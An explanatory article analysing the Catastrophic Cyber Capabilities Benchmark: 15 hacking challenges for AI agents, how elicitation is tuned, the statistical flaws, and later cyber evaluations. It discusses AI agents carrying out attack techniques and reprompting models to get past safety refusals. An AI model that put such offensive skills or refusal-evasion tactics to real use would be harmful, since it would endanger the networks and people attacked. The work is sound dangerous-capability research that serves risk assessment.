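# The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)

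## What is 3CB, and what was it built to measure?

The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, or 3CB, is a set of 15 hacking exercises for AI systems, together with software that runs them in an isolated computing environment. Andrey Anurin, Jonathan Ng, Kibo Schaffer, Jason Schreiber and Esben Kran of Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, built it with the help of a grant from the Foresight Institute. They wanted to know how well existing language models could carry out real attackers' techniques without human help. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024) presented the exercises on 10 October 2024 and was revised on 2 November. The citation on the benchmark's website adds a sixth author, Ziyue Wang.

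3CB tests LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is a model combined with software that lets it take actions and read the results. In 3CB, the agent acts by sending keystrokes to a terminal, a text window that administrators and attackers use to control a computer. This matters for security because an agent can attempt a break-in, read the error message and try something else, whereas a chatbot can only explain how a break-in works.

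This is one reason AI developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause serious harm if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. A recent example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which a British and an American government institute jointly tested the hacking skills of a model that the company Moonshot AI had launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download by 27 July.

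Many cyber evaluations borrow their format from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player must find and exploit a weakness in a system to obtain a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 such tasks, describes a range from toy puzzles to accurate simulations of professional hacking. The format gives an agent a definite goal, which is also why *PACEbench* (2025), a later test, treats CTFs as a way to assess cyber risk. Scoring is also easy, since a program only has to check whether the agent has the right string.

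The word "catastrophic" in 3CB's name refers to the outcomes that worry its authors. They mention power cuts in Ukraine and a single piece of malware, NotPetya, that did more than $1.8 billion of damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also includes NotPetya among the historical precedents in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describes how companies identify worst-case scenarios. None of 3CB's 15 exercises simulates a catastrophe. Each tests one skill that a large attack might need, and the authors assume that a well-chosen sample of these skills is informative about the full set.

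### What the authors found wanting in earlier tests

Some existing tests consisted only of questions. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cyber topics, but a model that answers them correctly may still fail at practical tasks in a terminal. Interactive tests mostly reused tasks from public competitions. Cybench, for example, took its 40 tasks from four competitions. Models learn from text on the public web, so a model may have seen a competition task or its solution during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Anurin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this problem by Haimes and colleagues, including Kran and Schreiber, who also co-wrote the 3CB paper.

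Benchmarks that reuse competition tasks also inherit the competitions' categories. Competitions favour subjects such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), so even a large collection of their tasks may not cover the range of what attackers do. The authors also objected that a count of solved puzzles gives policymakers little idea of what a model could do in the real world. Apart Research's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3cb)*, the project's public code repository, gives the aim as solving problems of "legibility, coverage, and generalization".

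### How the design responds

The authors based 3CB's coverage on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American nonprofit MITRE began using internally in 2013 and published in 2015. They chose it over alternatives such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain because it was the most widely adopted and the most comprehensive.

ATT&CK has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one stage of an operation, such as obtaining passwords. MITRE describes a technique as how the attacker achieves that purpose, and many techniques divide into sub-techniques. 3CB uses version 15.1, from April 2024, and only the part on company networks and cloud services, which the authors judged most relevant to catastrophes. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2024), that part contains 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. The authors count the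 techniques and sub-techniques together as 637 skills, and they aimed to write at least one challenge for every tactic.

3CB uses original challenges instead of collected ones to avoid memorization. But contributors to the repository are invited to take inspiration from existing CTF tasks, and the techniques come from a public catalogue full of worked examples. A model could not have seen the particular puzzles before October 2024, though it could well have read about the methods, as a human attacker would have.

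Each challenge should also demonstrate its technique realistically, so that an official can be told what a model did as well as how many points it scored. On the benchmark's website, Anurin and colleagues also attach warning levels to the number of challenges solved, with "limited potential risk" starting at eight and "high potential risk" at 13. These levels are easy to understand, but a plain count gives every challenge the same weight, however much harm the skill could do. The realism is also modest. Under the repository's guidelines, a model of roughly GPT-4's ability should be able to finish each task in about 20 steps, and contributors should not over-engineer the setting. The first of these guidelines ties the difficulty to the models of 2024.

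The remaining goal is open-endedness. A challenge sets the objective and lets the agent choose how to reach it, so that testers can compare the approaches of different models or people. This conflicts slightly with the goal of demonstration. If a challenge can be solved in several ways, an agent may reach the flag without using the technique that the challenge is supposed to demonstrate, and only someone who reads the record of the run will notice.

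### Choosing 15 challenges out of 637 possibilities

The authors rated every technique and sub-technique on two three-point scales. One scale, "Priority", measured relevance to the benchmark. The lowest rating meant "do not implement", the middle one meant possibly relevant but unnecessary for a first version, and the highest meant the team should strongly consider the technique.

"Simulation complexity" measured how much of the world a challenge would have to imitate. Techniques at the easy end needed no simulated organisation, network traffic or human behaviour. Those in the middle needed simulated networks, hardware or other technical surroundings. Those at the hard end needed simulated people and would probably also raise legal problems.

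Anurin and colleagues report that a cybersecurity expert did the scoring, but they mention no second rater and no formula for weighing the two scales against each other. The procedure is sensible for a small team, but it makes 3CB a hand-picked sample. It puts techniques that work by deceiving people at a disadvantage, although they matter a good deal in real intrusions. The Initial Access challenge does include a victim, but the victim is automated and the agent knows in advance how it will behave. Since the 15 were not drawn at random, a model's success rate on them can't be used to estimate its success rate on all 637.

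### Does 3CB cover all 14 tactics?

The authors state that the challenges cover every ATT&CK tactic. The table below counts them by the labels in the October 2024 paper.

| Tactic | The attacker's purpose | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information to plan an attack | 1 | 0 |
| Resource Development | Building or acquiring tools, accounts and infrastructure | 0 | 0 |
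| Initial Access | Getting into the network | 1 | 0 |
| Execution | Running hostile code | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeping a foothold | 1 | 0 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gaining higher permissions | 2 | 0 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoiding detection | 2 | 0 |
| Credential Access | Stealing account names and passwords | 0 | 1 |
| Discovery | Learning the layout of the system | 1 | 0 |
| Lateral Movement | Moving on to other machines | 0 | 1 |
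| Collection | Gathering data of interest | 1 | 0 |
| Command and Control | Communicating with compromised machines | 0 | 1 |
| Exfiltration | Carrying data out | 1 | 0 |
| Impact | Disrupting or destroying systems and data | 1 | 0 |

That makes 13 tactics, with Resource Development missing, probably because one challenge is mislabeled. The paper's results list one of the two Defense Evasion challenges under technique number T1587, which belongs to Resource Development in ATT&CK. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020), the entry for T1587, covers attackers who build their own malware, exploits and self-signed certificates. MITRE created the entry in October 2020, well before version 15.1. The mix-up would be understandable, because MITRE's description of Resource Development mentions stolen code-signing certificates as an aid to Defense Evasion.

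A later adaptation of 3CB supports this reading. It is part of Inspect Evals, which Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced as a repository of community-contributed evaluations. In this adaptation, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the name of the same challenge begins with "resourcedevelopment".

In a second mismatch, one of the challenges labeled Privilege Escalation is numbered T1552 in the results, the number the website uses for the Credential Access challenge. If the numbers are right and the labels wrong, Credential Access has two challenges and Privilege Escalation has one. All 14 tactics then have at least one challenge, so the claim probably holds for version 15.1, though the paper's table contradicts it.

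A more serious problem is that a tactic can count as covered after very little testing. Fifteen challenges are about 2.4% of 637 techniques and sub-techniques. An agent that manages one form of privilege escalation may fail at all the others, and an agent that fails the test may be able to use a different form. Later readers can easily miss this limitation. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists 3CB's coverage as 100%, but that figure refers to 15 out of 15 challenges, not to the 637 techniques and sub-techniques.

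The 3CB paper describes the benchmark as version 1.0 and its set of challenges as a sample. It lists the thin coverage of techniques as a limitation and invites others to extend the set to all 637 techniques. This fairly answers the charge of overclaiming, but no expansion has appeared publicly. Apart's repository has eight commits and no published releases, and the Inspect Evals version has only 11 tasks.

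MITRE has since changed the catalogue. Its *Updates* (2026) for April split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the total to 15. If one of 3CB's Defense Evasion challenges belongs to Resource Development, the one left may well not cover both new tactics. By October, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and some of the new ones concern AI.

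### Eleven public challenges and four withheld

The authors released 11 challenges and withheld the four they considered most difficult, out of concern that attackers might use the challenges and the accompanying software to train capable agents. A task that automatically detects success can supply the reward signal for training by trial and error. They still released the software, arguing that it adds little to what a person gets by querying a model directly. That argument seems inconsistent with their own finding that small changes in an agent's set-up can greatly change its success.

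The four also serve as a holdout set, kept private so that later models cannot have trained on them. Some details are public, however. The paper summarises all 15 challenges in a line or so each and shows the end of a successful run on the Lateral Movement challenge, and the authors pointed readers to a recorded run on the Execution challenge on their website.

The four withheld challenges are the only ones the paper labels as Execution, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, and Command and Control. An outsider with the 11 released challenges can therefore test nine tactics, or eleven if one challenge really belongs to Resource Development and another to Credential Access, as their technique numbers suggest. The Inspect Evals version covers fewer tactics still, with no tasks for Persistence or Exfiltration. Nine of its 11 tasks match the paper's table, and the other two are a programming exercise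 and a web-navigation task.

The novelty claim holds for the models that the authors tested in 2024, but not for models trained since, because the 11 challenges have been on the public web for two years. The instructions in Inspect Evals use Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, as an example, and we can't assume that its training data excluded the tasks. The holdout set only partly solves this problem. If a new model did much better on the 11 public challenges than on the four held-out ones, memorization could be the reason, but the authors chose those four for their difficulty, so a gap would be likely anyway.

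## How does 3CB look for the best a model can do?

Whether a language model passes a challenge can depend on its instructions. Anurin and colleagues argue that any serious test of a skill has to include elicitation, the search for the prompts and settings that bring out the best a model can do. Someone deciding whether to regulate a model needs to know what it could do for a user who has worked out how to get results from it, so only the best result should count. Good prompts do not transfer reliably from one model to another, and different challenges need different prompts, so testers have to search separately for every pair of model and challenge.

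Later experience supports the premise about prompts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, describes current methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

Anurin and colleagues also count a refusal as a failure of elicitation. A refusal shows that one prompt does not work, and an attacker could try another. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but if a model refuses however the task is worded, its refusal offers protection, and 3CB still scores it the same as incompetence. This happened with some of OpenAI's o1 results.

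The best result a model can reach also depends on who elicits it. AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill with elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. An official who worries mainly about amateurs might also want to know how a model performs with an ordinary prompt, but a score that keeps only the best configuration leaves that out.

### One run from start to finish

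3CB runs its challenges with a harness, software that passes messages between the agent and its isolated environment and records success or failure. A single configuration file for each challenge describes the environment, sets rules such as the maximum number of turns, and lists the prompts testers can use.

The harness builds the environment from one or more networked Docker containers, which are isolated software packages that act much like small separate computers. It resets them between runs so that an agent cannot use anything left over from an earlier one. To start a run, it sends the model a message explaining the problem. The model replies in text, and the harness extracts the intended action, types it into a simulated terminal on the main container, and sends back what appears on the screen as the next message. This repeats until the agent obtains the flag or the run meets a failure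 condition, such as reaching the turn limit.

3CB's terminal stays open between commands, whereas some harnesses execute each command separately and return the output. An agent can therefore page through a long text or interrupt a program that hangs, as a person would. Output that doesn't fit scrolls off the top, and the agent can go back for it. The harness also stores as much data as possible about each run, which helps testers tell a model's mistakes from faults in the software.

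### What testers may change

An agent configuration is the set of prompts and settings a model uses to attempt a challenge. Testers can reword the instructions and change the communication protocol, which is the format in which the model must write its actions. AISI later built a similar option into Inspect Cyber, its toolkit for testing cyber agents. The toolkit can generate variants of a test with different prompts or tools.

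Anurin and colleagues ran every configuration at least ten times because a model's output varies from run to run. They set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to each model's standard value, or to 0.7 if it had none. They avoided a temperature of zero, which makes the output deterministic, reasoning that models then do worse at creative and complex tasks.

Prompts can also give too much away. The designer of a challenge decides what a configuration may include, so that nobody wins by telling the model the answer. The project's repository includes an instruction to contributors not to "go overboard on hinting" and a rough test, which is that a general agent should in theory be able to get through the challenge. Explaining how to format an action clearly passes this test and naming the weakness to exploit presumably fails it, but there is no rule for the many possible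 hints in between.

Contributors to the 3CB repository are supposed to look for places where a model misunderstands its surroundings, the problem or the protocol. The standard for accepting a new configuration is that at least one model does better with it on at least one task. This doesn't help much in telling a clearer explanation from a stronger hint or a lucky batch of runs, since all three can meet the standard.

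### The protocol experiment

How much do such details matter? Testing every possible rewording would have cost too much, so Anurin and colleagues varied the communication protocol as a cheap stand-in for changes to the prompt in general. It alters the same part of the output for every model. They compared three formats, XML, JSON and Markdown, which are common ways of marking up text so that a program can find its parts, and analysed the results with a linear mixed-effects model:

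$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta P_{ij} + \gamma M_{ij} + \delta P_{ij} M_{ij} + u_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

- $y_{ij}$ is the outcome of run $i$ on challenge $j$: 1 if the agent completed the challenge and 0 if it did not.
- $P_{ij}$ is the protocol in that run, and $M_{ij}$ is the language model.
- $\alpha$ is the intercept, the expected outcome for the protocol and language model that serve as the baseline.
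- $\beta$ is the effect of changing the protocol, and $\gamma$ the effect of changing the language model.
- $\delta$ is the interaction, which allows a protocol to help one language model more than another.
- $u_j$ is the random effect of the challenge, meaning how much easier or harder challenge $j$ is than the average. The authors assume that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_u^2$.
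- $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation between runs, also normal, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$.

Protocols and language models are categories rather than quantities, so $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ each stand for a set of coefficients. The interaction is the interesting part because it can show whether the best format differs between models.

GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON (p < 0.001). The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model also differed markedly between formats, and XML generally did better than both other formats. Format made little difference for Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 72B. The authors found no straightforward reason why some models were sensitive to format and others were not.

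A gap of almost 25 points from formatting alone is large enough to change how models rank, which is a good argument against testing every model with one fixed set-up. It is less clear that XML is the better format. The advice in the repository for people writing a new challenge is to start with the XML protocol. If the authors worked that way, they would have refined their prompts using XML, which would have put the other two formats at a disadvantage.

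The statistical analysis also has weaknesses. The equation treats a outcome that can only be 0 or 1 as a continuous quantity with normal errors, so it can predict completion rates below 0% or above 100%. It also assumes the same amount of scatter everywhere, although results vary less on a challenge that a model nearly always passes than on one it passes half the time. The usual remedy is a logistic mixed model, which works with the odds of success. The linear version's coefficients are easier to read because they are in percentage points, and an effect as big as GPT-4o's would probably remain in a logistic model. The p-values call for more caution, because the equation gives each challenge its own level of difficulty but assumes that a switch of protocol changes a model's results equally on all of them. If the effect varies from challenge to challenge, 15 challenges are a small sample, however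 many times each was run.

Anurin and colleagues used the same equation to compare models' performance, replacing $P$ with the language model and $M$ with the challenge. The challenge therefore appears twice, as a fixed effect and as the random effect $u_j$. Because each challenge's fixed coefficient can already account for its difficulty, the data don't determine how to divide that difficulty between the two terms. This doesn't necessarily affect a comparison of two models on the same challenge, but it makes the estimate of $\sigma_u^2$ meaningless.

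### Two ways of summing up the runs

The completion rate is the share of runs in which an agent obtains the flag. For each model and challenge, Anurin and colleagues report only the rate for the configuration that did best. They also say a model has solved a challenge "in principle" if it succeeded at least once, under any configuration. They chose this yes-or-no measure because they expect that an attacker with a lot of computing power could find a better configuration than theirs, so a model that rarely succeeded in their tests might succeed often for the attacker.

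If any success counts, the result depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 3% chance of success per run, all $n$ runs fail with probability $0.97^n$, so the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.97^n$. That is 26% for 10 runs, 68% for 37 runs and over 99% for 228 runs. (This calculation and the others below are not in the 3CB paper.) These are the minimum, average and maximum numbers of runs per combination in the paper, and the median is 20. Two equally able models could therefore get different labels because one had more tries. The paper gives no reason for the uneven counts. If the researchers kept running hard challenges until a run succeeded, the label would favour the models they were most curious about.

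There is a standard way to put unequal counts on the same footing, which Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use for their own tests. Given $c$ successes in $k_0$ runs of a task, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{k_0 - c}{k} \Big/ \binom{k_0}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain no success. A model with 7 successes in 228 runs would get a pass@10 of 27%, which can fairly be compared with the result of a model that had only ten runs. Evaluators use different values of $k$. In Wei and colleagues' list, Cybench allows 3 attempts, a joint British and American test of o1 allowed 10, and the tests in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30.

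The completion rate under the best configuration has a different problem. Suppose that five configurations all truly succeed half the time and that each gets ten runs. By luck some will score above five and some below, and the tester reports the highest. If $F(m)$ is the probability that a single configuration scores $m$ or less, the expected top score is

$$\sum_{m=0}^{9} \left(1 - F(m)^5\right) \approx 6.8$$

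So the tester will on average report about 68% for a model whose true rate is 50%. 3CB has about five configurations per challenge, with 80 spread over 15 challenges. The bias shrinks with more runs and is smaller if one configuration really is much better than the rest.

Running the chosen configuration again and reporting only the new runs would remove the bias. Anurin and colleagues write that they used the best configuration for each model and challenge and ran each combination ten times, but this could mean either new runs or the same runs they used to choose the configuration. A later protocol from AISI explicitly calls for this kind of discipline, including a suitable baseline, a pilot study and the usual machine learning precautions against test data leakage.

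Later users have not always distinguished between the two summaries. *LLM agents security duality* lists 73% simply as GPT-4o's success rate, although it is an average over hand-picked configurations. The documentation for the Inspect Evals version lists that 73% beside its own result for GPT-4o, 81.8%, which is the share of tasks solved under at least one prompt. It warns that the figures are not directly comparable because this version uses different prompts and omits the communication protocols. The figures also measure different things on different sets of tasks.

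### Is the result a "worst-case lower bound"?

Anurin and colleagues intend their evaluation as a "worst-case lower bound" on a model's offensive capabilities. The term "lower bound" fits the solved-in-principle label well. If an agent has obtained the flag by the intended route even once, the model can do the task, and better elicitation can only add to the list of solved tasks. The term fits the completion rate less well, since picking the best of several noisy results can push the figure above the configuration's true rate.

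The term "worst-case" is harder to defend. For a safety decision, the worst case is the most that a model could do for a determined attacker, so it requires an upper bound, which 3CB can't supply. If a model fails ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that figure covers only the configurations tried. The 3CB paper says that the variation between configurations suggests the tests have not reached the limit of what each model can do. An official should therefore not use an unsolved challenge as evidence that a model is safe, though a solved one can be used as evidence that it is dangerous.

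One success in many runs may also exaggerate the danger in some settings. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own machine, from targets that failed attempts can change, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Repeated attempts help a great deal when the target can be reset, but otherwise the attacker may get only one try. 3CB resets its containers, so it treats every target as resettable, and a model that succeeds in 3% of runs looks more useful to an attacker than it would be against a live network that reacts to failed attempts.

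### How far elicitation has moved later scores

Research since 2024 has mostly supported the concern that casual tests underestimate models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which published scores were far too low. The original study of InterCode-CTF, a set of tasks from a high-school competition, reported scores of at most 40%, but a team that included Petrov and Volkov got GPT-4o to 92% after five weeks' work. Another group raised success on one type of task in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 100% by changing the agent.

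Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, entered the same kind of agent in two hacking competitions in March 2025. It solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first and 5 of 62 in the second, where the best AI entrant solved 20. They blame the second result on their harness, which they had not designed to work with external machines. About two thirds of the challenges in that competition required this. They propose paying outside teams to compete at eliciting a model's best performance, so that a result depends less on one group's assumptions.

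Improving an agent can also take little computing. Wei and colleagues limited themselves to eight hours on one advanced chip and raised an agent's success on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to its starting point, without help from a stronger model or outside information. Further attempts and longer runs brought diminishing returns.

Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, measured the effect of the harness by running one mid-range model in five different harnesses on 33 Cybench tasks. The model solved 15 tasks in each of the two best harnesses and 7 in the worst. Four harnesses combined solved 17, or 19 when the agents could share notes, but pooling them gives the model four tries at each task. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which builds such tools, although one of the company's own harnesses came last. That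 harness had strict caps on spending and turns, which may explain part of the gap.

The consulting firm Booz Allen took the opposite approach to 3CB's. For its Cyber Weapon Index, it gave 18 models the same bare access to a machine, without supporting software (a harness), to compare the models themselves. Claude Mythos led with 80 points and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. Yet Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos once it had an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* says this closed a 67-point gap, but that is the outlet's inference, since Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen sells cyber defences. The result fits the other evidence, but without a score nobody can tell how close the two models were. By 28 October, Booz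 Allen (2026) had extended the index to 30 models, still tested without a harness.

Booz Allen found that refusals also change with the set-up, which supports 3CB's view of refusals. However, its example does not fully support the general claim, because it compares an OpenAI model that refused a task with a related model, specially tuned for cyber work, that carried it out. The tuning may explain the difference.

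The choice of harness may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares results on software engineering tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. A harness of roughly 100 lines of code came within a point of the best. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison mixes two versions of Opus and covers software engineering rather than hacking.

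The length of a run, however, seems to matter more for recent models. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI could not separate the harness's contribution from the model's. It asks evaluators to publish their limits so that readers can tell a weak model from a run that ended too soon.

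## What did the models achieve, and how firm are the figures?

3CB tested models from six developers in 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest. The table gives completion rates for four of the models, averaged over the challenges, with the best configuration for each challenge. "Open weights" means anyone can download the model and run it.

| Model | Developer | Open weights | Average, 2024 |
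|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | 75% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Yes | 69% |
| Qwen 2 72B | Alibaba | Yes | 47% |

The differences among the top three are so small that repeating the tests could easily change their order. If each completion rate comes from ten runs, the standard error from chance alone is up to 4 percentage points for a model's average and up to 6 for the difference between two models. (This calculation and the others in this section are not from the paper.) Qwen's deficit of more than 20 points is too large for chance to explain.

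Anurin and colleagues also found that larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family. Their example is Llama 3.1, which they tested at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

In its abstract, 3CB contrasts leading models such as GPT-4o with "smaller open-source models", which had limited offensive capabilities. Their weakness went with size rather than openness, since the largest Llama was also open and came within six points of the leader. The strength of an open model in 2024 matters for policy because Meta can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can close the account of a customer who misuses GPT-4o.

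### Uneven results across the challenges

No model did well on everything. On one of the Defense Evasion challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in every run and GPT-4o in only 43%. Yet GPT-4o solved two of the hardest challenges, Execution and probably Command and Control, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved neither. Anurin and colleagues write that the randomness of the runs makes such differences hard to explain, but luck probably doesn't explain the Defense Evasion gap. Even with the fewest runs that fit these percentages and the ten-run minimum (10 for Claude and 14 for GPT-4o), two equally able models would produce a gap this large about four times in a thousand. Anurin and colleagues presumably chose the example because it was striking, which weakens this argument somewhat.

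3CB's formal test of the unevenness is less informative than the individual rates. The paper reports that performance differs substantially across challenges, with $\chi^2(14) = 52.37$ and $p < 0.001$. The test has 14 degrees of freedom, the number for a comparison of 15 categories. It may therefore show only that some challenges are harder than others, or that some models are better than others. A test of whether models have different strengths would compare all the combinations of 15 models and 15 challenges, which gives up to $14 \times 14 = 196$ degrees of freedom.

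The paper's coefficients are also easy to mistake for success rates. In an equation of this kind, a coefficient measures a difference from a baseline model and a baseline challenge, and the authors don't state which ones they used. GPT-4 Turbo's coefficient of 0.88 on one of the Privilege Escalation challenges therefore doesn't mean that it succeeded 88% of the time.

The Credential Access challenge was expected to be very easy, but its completion rate was 3%, and only GPT-4o solved it. 3CB suggests that irrelevant material may have distracted the models. The challenge is also one of the four withheld as the most difficult, so difficulty seems to have been judged at least partly by how the models did.

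The Execution challenge was the hardest. Only one run succeeded, by GPT-4o. Anurin and colleagues consider this significant because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. One success shows that the model could do the task, because an agent is very unlikely to guess a secret string, but it gives almost no information about how often the model would succeed. One success in 10 runs is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. One in 228 runs, the most for any combination, is compatible with a rate of at most about 2.4%. In the paper's discussion, Anurin and colleagues present this run as a demonstration of open-ended exploration and creative problem-solving, and they don't mention there that it happened only once.

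### Which figures are right?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two averages, 59% and 75%. Anurin and colleagues give the 59% in an appendix to the paper, where they rank the model first and GPT-4o second. However, GPT-4o averaged 73% in the paper's main chart of results, according to the documentation of the Inspect Evals version, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. The best model can't have a lower average than the second best on the same measure, so 75% is almost certainly the figure to compare with GPT-4o's. The 59% may be left over from an earlier draft, since the same passage refers to a challenge by a name that isn't in the paper's list of 15. It could also be an average over all configurations instead of the best ones.

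Anurin and colleagues write that they evaluated 14 models, but they name 15: five from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, three from Meta, and one each from Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Perhaps they added one late and forgot to change the total. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main findings.

The missing runs matter more. The authors write that they evaluated the models on all challenges, but their chart marks some combinations of model and challenge as untested, and they don't explain how the averages treat these gaps. If a model averaged 70% on 13 challenges and would have failed the other two, its average over all 15 would be 61%. If the authors left out the untested challenges, two models' averages may cover different sets of tasks, and a gap of a few points between them would mean even less.

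### Refusals, and why o1 scored so low

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were among the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They did poorly on 3CB, and Anurin and colleagues blame "aggressive safety filtering". Since 3CB scores refusals as failures, these results don't distinguish refusal from inability. The researchers thought that more attempts with different prompts might have got past the refusals, but one full run of the benchmark cost about $500, and they couldn't afford enough runs.

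On Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark, the Stanford AIMS Lab ranked o1-preview second of eight models, ahead of GPT-4o. This suggests that o1 had the ability to do such tasks, so 3CB's figures for o1 are useless as estimates of its skill. They do show that its safeguards withstood a small research team with a limited budget, which is useful to know if the likely attacker is no better equipped.

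That result also fits poorly with one of the paper's broader conclusions, that safety training has limited effect because better prompts can avoid refusals and improve performance. This may well be true of most models Anurin and colleagues tested, but they had to leave the question open for o1.

Among the other models, a manual review of runs found no major effect of refusals on the results. Researchers often look for refusals by searching for apologies, since models tend to apologise when they decline a request. In 3CB, however, many of the apologies came from models that had tried the task and were apologising for their own incompetence. An automatic count of apologies would therefore have suggested far more refusals than there were and made weak models look cautious.

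The opposite mistake, counting a refusal as an ordinary failure, is also possible. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares a coding model with three others on Cybench, describes possible "soft refusals" by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in which the model gave general advice on solving a challenge but never carried out the steps. Such a response contains no apology or open refusal, and a scoring program records it as a failure. Anurin and colleagues propose classifying every message a model sends, instead of only whole runs. That would help with both mistakes, though someone would still have to decide whether a model that offers only advice is unwilling or unable to go further.

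### What does a high score mean?

The high scores of 2024 are partly a result of how the challenges were designed. Under the guidelines in the project's repository, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a model like GPT-4 should be able to finish a task in about 20 steps, and a simple set-up is fine as long as it models some cyber capability "and the model succeeds". If designers keep the tasks that GPT-4 can do, its successor, GPT-4o, will naturally do well on them, so GPT-4o's 73% partly shows that the designers met their own target.

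The guideline can't explain everything, because it is advice to contributors and the original set didn't follow it strictly, as the Execution and Credential Access challenges show. It also distorts the scores themselves more than the comparisons between models. Tasks pitched at GPT-4's level are good for separating models of that level from weaker ones, which is where 3CB found its clearest differences, but they are poor at separating stronger models from one another, because the benchmark can't measure what else a model can do once it has solved all 15.

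The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) says that its tasks are probably toys compared with real operations, though other benchmarks are probably even more toy-like, and that it cannot claim its results generalize to the real world. It leaves out the manipulation of people because other tests cover it, but notes that real attacks combine manipulation with technical work. It also says that the most advanced evaluations were probably taking place inside AI companies, at AISI and among their contractors.

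Anurin and colleagues write that leading models can complete "complex offensive cyber operations" on their own and that completing a challenge accurately reflects a model's ability to apply the technique. The second claim is defensible for the exact version of the technique in the challenge. But the first goes beyond the evidence, since each challenge isolates one skill and an operation requires an attacker to combine many. GPT-4o, for example, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI also wrote in 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. If that fairly describes roughly the generation that 3CB tested, an average above 70% suggests that many of its challenges were at beginner level.

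There is some direct evidence that exercises overstate what models can do. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether models can break defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences written in the style of CTF exercises, but only 6 of 51 real ones. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke fewer of the exercises (13) but more of the real defences (11). The exercise scores therefore overstated how well both models could break real defences, and ranked the two models in the wrong order. Breaking such defences is a narrow specialty, and nobody has run the same comparison with 3CB's challenges, so the gap may be a different size there. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a higher 3CB score is more dangerous in practice.

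### The nearest thing to a replication

By the time they published, the authors thought that Inspect, AISI's general software for running evaluations, had made their own harness nearly obsolete, and they wrote that if they were starting again they would contribute to Inspect directly. 3CB now has an Inspect Evals version, and its documentation contains the only independent result for the benchmark. GPT-4o scored 0.818 (9 of 11 tasks) in a single run, with a standard error of 0.116.

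This result doesn't necessarily confirm the original 73% or show a small improvement on it, because an average completion rate and a share of tasks solved under at least one prompt can differ widely. If a model succeeds half the time with each of two prompts, its completion rate is 50%, but it has a 75% chance of solving the task at least once when it tries each prompt once. The result isn't equivalent to 3CB's solved-in-principle label either, because that label is based on at least ten runs per configuration. The documentation therefore recommends ten repeats, though the published score comes from one.

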